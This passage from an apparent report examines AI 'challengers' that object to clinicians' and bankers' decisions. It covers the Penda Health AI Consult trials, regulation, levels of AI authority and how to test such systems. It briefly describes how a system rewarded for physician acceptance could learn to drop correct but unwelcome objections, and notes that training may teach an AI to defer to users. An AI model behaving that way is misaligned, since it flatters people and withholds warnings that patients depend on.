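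The participants were not specialists, and none of the four forms of help was a challenge, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a safety net. The software also needs feedback on whether each decision was right, which arrives within minutes in an online experiment but can take years in breast screening. A hospital might be tempted to reward the system whenever a physician accepts a flag, because it would know that immediately. The system would then learn to raise objections that physicians like and drop unwelcome ones, even when they are right.

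Physicians would also draw conclusions from a blank screen, as they would if a recommender hid some of its answers. In PRAIM, a blank screen always meant the same thing because the thresholds were the same for every radiologist. With an adaptive system, it could mean that the AI is unsure or that the software expects this physician to do better without help.

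## Getting challenges answered

Even a well-chosen challenge does nothing if the person who receives it carries on as before. Some of the best evidence on how people respond comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma and treat everything from ear infections to high blood pressure, often with no specialist to ask. In 2025, Penda gave about half of these officers AI Consult, a safety net built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

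### How AI Consult raises an objection

AI Consult runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a key field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to change anything.

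Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one alert that worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it without the alert. She also said the tool's suggestions help her about half the time.

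Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. In an earlier version, clinicians had to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. A hospital with a chest-pain challenger would have the same problem if the objection arrived after the physician had told the man he could go home.

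### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda chose at random which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. After a one-month settling-in period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors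 fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent.

The raters often disagreed. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not know who had the tool, so their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a difference than to have created one. The raters also saw only the notes, which is more worrying because a clinician who writes more can look more careful without treating the patient differently. By the end of the study, a typical note ran to about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

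The alerts matched the physicians' ratings only moderately well. Physicians found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and 34 per cent where it was green. A clinician who takes a green alert as proof of correct treatment will therefore often be wrong, at least by the raters' strict standard.

### What made clinicians respond

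At first, clinicians mostly ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an alert still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the early weeks this was 35 to 40 per cent, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

Penda's managers then began to follow up. In every clinic, a respected colleague explained the tool and coached the others each week. Each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against everyone else's, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without it. During the first month, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4 per cent, which could easily be chance.

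Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the software faster and revised its instructions during the first month. The best tenth of clinicians got their rate down to zero, but the rate rose again towards the end among those with the highest rates. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians may have stopped engaging with the tool.

Ranking clinicians in this way may also encourage them to turn red lights green by changing the notes instead of the treatment, because AI Consult assesses the notes. An organisation that rewards people for resolving alerts should check a sample of the resolved alerts against evidence the clinician doesn't enter, such as test results or pharmacy dispensing records.

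Responding to the alerts took time, and visits lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. But clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check on any part of the notes came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it hardly changed among the others.

Two of the deaths show the danger of alerts going unanswered. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the group that could not see them. The other was a baby with a fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access to AI Consult. It recommended giving oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alert, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not reliably display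 red alerts.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards, but about 60 per cent had not answered the follow-up call. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients much more closely in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or hospital care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

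Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). The raw odds of failure were about 8 per cent higher with the tool, but 23 per cent lower after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23 per cent of the patients seen with the tool and 9 per cent of those seen without it. The Pipeline clinic accounted for 2 and 13 per cent respectively. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse. Invented figures for two clinics illustrate this.

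| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

In this example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because half of its patients come from the clinic with sicker patients, compared with a quarter of the other patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It probably explains much of the reversal in the trial. The estimated effect there favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

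The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients at the same clinics. But its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the trial does not show that the tool helped. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure describes the adjusted odds, and the group with the tool actually had eight more failures.

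### Better notes without a proven gain for patients

The tool improved the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it.

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts. They judged 91.8 per cent to be safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. They fully followed 195 outputs, so they did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 that the physicians judged safe and appropriate. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28 per cent of cases.

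Poor uptake may therefore explain why better advice did not clearly lead to better health. The trial left clinicians free to ignore the alerts and added no incentives to follow them. But partial responses are hard to interpret, because a clinician who orders the recommended test but leaves out some recommended advice may have done everything that mattered to the patient.

The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been rating some of the model's writing. The researchers found little improvement in what clinicians did for the particular conditions they examined. Among patients with a fever, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42 per cent with the tool and 46 per cent without it. Among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17 per cent started treatment when clinicians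 had the tool and 24 per cent when they did not. These groups had fewer than 200 patients each, and neither difference was significant.

One result suggests that the tool did change prescribing. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. However, the researchers made this comparison after the trial, and clinicians may just have chosen cheaper antibiotics.

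Many of the mistakes may also have had no effect within two weeks. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of patients in the trial. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, rarely brings the patient back to the clinic. Patients in the 2025 study whose medicines were inappropriate were even less likely to seek care elsewhere (8 per cent) than those whose medicines were appropriate (12 per cent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. The benefit of finding a baby's heart defect could also take much longer than 14 days to appear.

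Clinicians with and without the tool also worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other, which would have made the groups more alike. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so there may have been less to improve than elsewhere.

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. But a tool that improved records and little else could have produced the same results. A hospital shouldn't assume that a challenger helps patients just because reviewers prefer the notes.

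### Effective challenge in banks

Penda had to persuade clinicians to respond to the alerts. Banks have had the same difficulty with the people who check their financial models, and since 2011 US regulators have used the term "effective challenge" for criticism that gets results. The older guidance, which appears in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depended on three conditions:

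- **Competence.** The challengers need enough technical knowledge to criticise the model.
- **Incentives.** They should be separate from the people who built it, and the bank's pay and culture should reward them for speaking up.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers, so that someone acts on what they find.

The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, also warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because they are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, a loan officer with a sales target has little reason to ask why the AI approved a loan.

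Many descriptions of these rules are now out of date because the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 text. The new guidance still includes effective challenge, for which the conditions are now expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing and influence to bring about change. Independence has replaced incentives, and the passage no longer mentions pay. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

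The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. A bank that uses a language model to challenge loan decisions must therefore choose its own controls. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that examiners will still ask such a bank what its effective challenge is. That seems right, since the regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for systems outside the guidance.

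The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. It covers AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence", and lists independent challenge among 16 areas that examiners may consider. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do, rather than to how advanced the software is. A simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

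The regulators wrote the three older conditions, competence, incentives and influence, for people who challenge models, but the conditions can also be used to test an AI that challenges people. A bank can check the AI's competence by testing it on past mistakes. The AI has no salary to protect, but training may have taught it to give way to its user, which is a poor incentive for a challenger. It has no influence unless the bank provides some. At Penda, most of the alerts were sound from the start, and clinicians began to act on them when managers used their own influence to support the AI.

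### Human oversight in EU and US rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override it or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is close to two of the banks' three conditions.

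These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, including certain uses in employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
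| AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

The listed stand-alone uses also include assessing a person's creditworthiness and helping judges apply the law. The second group includes medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

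Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects a person's power to overrule an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to respond when an AI objects to a person's decision. A hospital could comply with it and still let physicians dismiss every warning unread. The Act comes closest to requiring a second opinion in its rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

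Formal human approval may not be enough either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. The court held that the score itself can count as an automated decision under EU data protection law if lenders draw strongly on it. A bank therefore can't assume it avoids the rules on automated decisions just because a loan officer approves whatever the score implies.

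In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly decides which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
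4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The AI systems that read mammograms fail the first condition. A challenger that reads a patient's notes might qualify, and the fourth condition is a legal reason to have it quote the record and explain its objection. The chest-pain challenger would be a harder case, because the FDA considers that a professional making an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis for a system's output.

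The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device, which favoured software that lists several options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes it easier to offer a recommender without going through device regulation. Neither version requires a physician to answer a challenge. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

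### Directors who rely on AI

A company's directors remain responsible for its decisions when they use AI. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, and outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that an expert is competent in the matter, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care. The law only covers experts who are persons, so a board that takes advice directly from a chatbot probably can't count on that part of the protection. The board's position is stronger if a finance director checks the AI's analysis and presents it as their own report.

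Directors also have to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company in about two hours, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement. A board would be making a similar mistake if it accepted an AI's recommendation to buy a competitor without asking what the recommendation was based on. Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, so directors face less personal risk than the case suggests.

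The exemption does not cover bad faith. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. If an AI repeatedly warns that a factory is unsafe, and the board sees the warnings but does nothing, the log could become evidence against the directors. It would be short-sighted for a company to avoid keeping a log for this reason, because a record of a sensible reply is also the board's best defence.

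The UK Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice, including from software, but they must make the decision themselves.

### How much authority to give the challenger

These laws rarely require anyone to answer an AI's objection, so the organisation has to make its own rule. It can choose among four levels of authority, which the chest-pain case illustrates.

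| Authority | What happens when the AI objects to the discharge | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The physician sees the objection and may ignore it | The physician for the discharge, and the hospital for the quality of the alerts |
| Written reply | The physician must record a reason before discharging the patient | The same people, with a record of the physician's reasoning |
| Escalation | A consultant reviews the case and decides | The consultant for the decision, and the physician for the facts in the record |
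| Veto | The discharge cannot go ahead until someone with authority lifts the block | The managers who gave the AI this power, and whoever can lift the block |

The last column lists who should answer for the decision inside the hospital. A court may divide the blame differently, but it can't hold the AI liable. The AI's maker may share responsibility. New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so people harmed by a defective AI system will find it easier to claim against its maker.

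AI Consult was advisory, although clinicians had to acknowledge its red alerts. Acknowledging an alert takes one click and doesn't show that anyone has thought about it. Writing a reply takes more effort, and there is good evidence that requiring one can work. In a 2016 trial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Meeker and colleagues had some American clinicians type a justification into the patient's record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that probably didn't need one. The rate of such prescriptions fell from 23 to 5 per cent, compared with 24 to 13 per cent in the control group. The prompts came from simple rules rather than AI, and the right answer was usually clear, so written replies may help less with harder decisions.

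Written replies are practical only if alerts are rare. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and at the end of the 2025 study about 35 per cent of visits with the tool began with a red alert. At that rate, one-minute replies would take clinicians over 2,300 hours a year, and most would soon start pasting in the same sentence. The organisation should also ask for a short reason when people accept an objection. If only those who disagree have to write something, a tired physician may give in to a false challenge to save time.

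Whether to go further depends on the consequences of being wrong. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 planned discharges, 50 of them mistaken, in which a safety net objects to 30 of the mistakes and to 38 sound discharges. It assumes that a physician acts on 60 per cent of correct objections and 5 per cent of false ones. For escalation, it uses figures from the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, in which tiebreakers sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong.

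| | Mistaken discharges stopped | Sound discharges stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 18 | 2 |
| Escalation | 21 | 20 |
| Veto | 30 | 38 |

If, as before, a missed heart attack counts as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, the veto is clearly the best choice. It stops 12 more mistakes than advice does but leads to 36 more unnecessary tests. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, advice would be best, with a net gain of 16 decisions. Escalation would gain only one, and the veto would lose eight.

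The figures for escalation are probably too pessimistic for a hospital. The tiebreakers in those datasets were often no more expert than the first person, while a consultant who can examine the patient should be better at rejecting false objections. Louis and colleagues studied a milder form of escalation in American mammography, in which a specialist reviewed the case but the first radiologist made the final decision and so remained answerable for it.

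The veto works well in this example because it only delays the discharge for another test. An AI that could permanently refuse surgery or a loan could do much more harm when it is wrong. The veto should therefore be limited to a pause that does little harm and is easy to reverse, and a named person should always be able to lift it. For chest pain, this could be the consultant on duty, who would record the reason. If no one on duty at night can lift the veto, the AI in practice makes the decision, and the managers who set up the system are answerable for what happens to the patient.

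## Testing whether the assignment works

A hospital that has given its AI a role still needs to test whether decisions improved. It should compare at least four ways of deciding the same kind of case: the physician alone, the AI alone, the physician with a recommender, and the physician with a challenger. Many evaluations leave out the AI alone, so they can report a gain when a physician does better with the AI than without it, even if the AI alone would have done better still.

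### Why the AI needs its own score

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people used the same kind of AI advice to identify birds and to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks, but people were much better at identifying birds. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier account of the trial by Everett and colleagues, also gives the AI's score when it worked alone.

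| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis in the trial by Everett and colleagues | 75% | 90% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |

Readers of the hotel reviews gained 14 percentage points with the AI's help, but they would have gained another four by accepting everything it told them. Without the "AI alone" column, their result would look like a success. The combination of people and AI beat both people alone and the AI alone only on the bird task. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors did worse than the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

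A hospital may have good legal and ethical reasons never to let an AI discharge a patient by itself. It still needs to know how accurate the AI is alone, to see how much accuracy the chosen procedure gives up. To measure this, the hospital only has to save the AI's answer to each case before the AI sees the physician's.

The 2024 paper is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when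 to trust the AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis provides little evidence about AI systems that challenge a decision after a person has made it.

The same team has since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of studies of generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the comparisons (9 per cent) come from experiments that also tested the AI working alone, so for the rest nobody can tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

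Results also vary greatly between experiments, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. There is even less evidence on clinicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, two of which measured accuracy. In the pooled estimate, language models made clinicians 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a large harm and a large benefit.

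Comparing a human-AI team with the better of staff alone and AI alone is slightly unfair to the team, because luck helps decide which of the two scored higher. An organisation can avoid this by using one set of cases to find out whether its staff or its AI is better, and a fresh set to compare the better one with the team.

Anyone using a study's results should check how it defines "synergy". Vaccaro and colleagues use the word only when a person and an AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses it for any improvement on the person alone, and reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points. People gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, teams gained nothing when it was wrong. A trial of a challenger should therefore report results separately for cases the AI gets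 wrong, since an overall average can hide them.

### Scoring a challenger

A challenger can change a decision for better or worse, so scoring it requires four numbers. Suppose physicians record a decision on each of 200 patients, read the challenger's output and then decide again. A panel determines the right answers without seeing the AI's output or knowing who made each decision.

| | Right after the challenge | Wrong after the challenge |
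|---|---|---|
| **Wrong at first (30)** | 12 errors corrected | 18 errors missed |
| **Right at first (170)** | 163 correct decisions kept | 7 correct decisions spoiled |

The challenger process corrected 40 per cent of the errors but made 4 per cent of the correct decisions wrong. Accuracy rose from 85 to 87.5 per cent, a net gain of five correct decisions.

Only the 19 decisions that changed help show whether this gain is real. If changes were as likely to do harm as good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur 36 per cent of the time. The result could easily be due to chance, even though the trial had 200 patients.

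Some of the 12 corrections might have happened anyway, because people catch mistakes when they look again. A comparison group should therefore reconsider its decisions for the same length of time without the AI. If that group corrected six errors and changed two correct decisions to wrong ones in the same number of cases, its net gain would be four correct decisions, and the challenger would have added only one more.

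The 18 missed errors need to be split by whether the challenger objected. If it raised no objection to 15 of them, the hospital needs a better model or a lower threshold for objecting. If it objected to 15 and physicians went ahead anyway, a better model would help little.

### Silent running and planted errors

Before showing anyone the AI's challenges, the organisation can run it on live cases and compare its output with what turned out to be right. This would expose a system that worked in the developer's tests but fails locally. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, already in use at hospitals, that did badly in an independent check. When one patient developed sepsis and another did not, the model gave the first a higher risk score only 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

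The silent period has to be long enough to include a fair number of errors. If 3 per cent of decisions are wrong, 1,700 cases will contain about 50 errors. A challenger that flags 35 of those 50 has a measured catch rate of 70 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 57 to 83 per cent.

The organisation should also follow up a random sample of cases in which the AI and the physician agree. If it investigates only disagreements, it will miss the mistakes they share. For chest pain, that might mean telephoning some of the patients whom both would have sent home.

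Withholding the software's warnings from the physician raises an ethical problem, because the software may detect a dangerous mistake that the physician has missed. A senior doctor outside the trial could review the most serious warnings and step in when necessary. The hospital would then score the physician's original decision, so that the intervention doesn't distort the results.

Silent running tests the model but not the people who will use it. The organisation can test them with planted errors, by slipping cases with known answers into ordinary work and recording what people do. Similarly, airport software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A hospital should use old or invented records and make sure that the test cannot affect real patients.

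The planted cases should include:

- a wrong decision that the challenger objects to, to see whether people respond;
- a wrong decision on which the challenger is silent, to see whether people still check for themselves;
- a correct decision with a false challenge, to see whether people can reject it.

An organisation that wants to prove its challenger works will be tempted to plant only the first kind of case, but the other two can reveal harm. In experiments that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Staff should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, people will be more alert than usual, and the results will be better than they would be in normal work.

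### Satisfaction and agreement

Software vendors often report how many recommendations users accept, because the system records this automatically. But a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the assignment works, since a physician who accepts every recommendation catches none of the AI's mistakes.

The same problem affects uptake, the share of challenges that people act on. Suppose two departments each receive 100 challenges, of which 50 are right, and each acts on 60, so both have an uptake of 60%. The first acts on 45 right challenges and 15 wrong ones, and the second on 25 right and 35 wrong. If acting on a right challenge always corrects an error and acting on a wrong one always spoils a correct decision, the first department gains 30 correct decisions and the second loses ten.

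Staff satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the assignment improves decisions. In the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. A month-long study of news headlines, described below, found that people can also think they are learning when they are not. It is still worth asking whether staff can tolerate a challenger, since they will find ways around one they hate.

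### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose 2.0 per cent of patients suffer a bad outcome after discharge, and the hospital hopes that a challenger will cut this to 1.5 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall (the trial's power), and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula is:

Cases per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

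Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Putting in the figures:

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.014775) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The hospital needs about 10,800 patients with the challenger and 10,800 without it. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which had a similar rate of treatment failure, had fewer than half as many in each group. The next table keeps the relative improvement at a quarter but varies how common the outcome is.

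| Fall in the bad outcome | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 15% | 900 |
| From 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| From 0.2% to 0.15% | 110,000 |

Choosing between the two roles takes even more cases, because their results probably differ less from each other than from the results without AI. If a recommender cut the rate to 1.7 per cent and a challenger cut it to 1.5, detecting that difference would take about 62,000 patients per arm. Testing the AI alone doesn't require a separate arm, because it can judge the same patients in the background.

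These figures assume that every patient is independent. In practice, patients of the same physician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information. If the trial assigns physicians to a role at random, it has to multiply the number of cases by:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per physician and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of the same physician's patients. With 100 patients each and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.99. The trial then needs about 21,500 patients and 215 physicians per arm. Following each physician for longer is a poor substitute for recruiting more of them. With 500 patients each, the trial would still need about 130 physicians per arm, and almost 65,000 patients. However many patients each one sees, it could never manage with fewer than 108.

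Assigning individual patients at random would avoid much of this, but the same physician would work with the challenger on some cases and without it on others. Habits learned from the challenger would carry over to the cases without it, making the two groups look more alike. A before-and-after comparison avoids that problem but mixes the effect of the AI with the effects of everything else that changed.

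Most hospitals can't run a trial large enough to measure an effect on rare harms. Even MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, was too small to show whether AI reduced cancers diagnosed between screenings. If the true rates matched those observed, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, detecting the difference with 80 per cent power would require about 590,000 women per arm.

A small trial without any harm is weak evidence of safety. After 3,000 discharges without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. A hospital can measure a more common mistake that leads to the harm, such as discharging patients whose blood was tested too early, and pool reports of deaths with other hospitals over several years. The mistake must have a well-established link to the harm, though, or the trial may show only that the records improved.

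### Whether people lose skill

A short trial can also miss changes in the people using the AI. The best-known example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. The AI marked possible growths on the screen during the examination, so it was closer to a recommender than a challenger. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the rate at which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in unaided examinations fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

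The study was observational, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. It included only 19 doctors, and the patients they saw before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

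*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that began before the Polish study came out and found no lasting effect. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
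|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors had a significant gain while using the AI. After they stopped using it, they performed almost exactly as they had before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of five percentage points, to about 23 per cent. That would be nearly as large as the Polish fall, so the study is only mildly reassuring.

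The two studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be of little help to a hospital that uses AI every day and has to manage without it during a breakdown. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. However, that study lasted three years, and the doctors may have improved with practice regardless of AI.

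Laboratory experiments suggest that how people use AI affects how well they later work without it. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked on fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then all continued without it. Those who had used it solved 71 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap between these last two groups may partly reflect who was in them.

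*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 704 people on influencing whether they ask AI for the complete answer. Between exercises, some participants saw how much help they had requested and what this might mean for their skills. Their odds of asking for the complete answer fell by about half, and they did better on a later test without AI. Offering extra points for working with less help made no detectable difference. A hospital could likewise show physicians how often they ask AI for the answer before working through a case.

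### Whether a challenger protects skill

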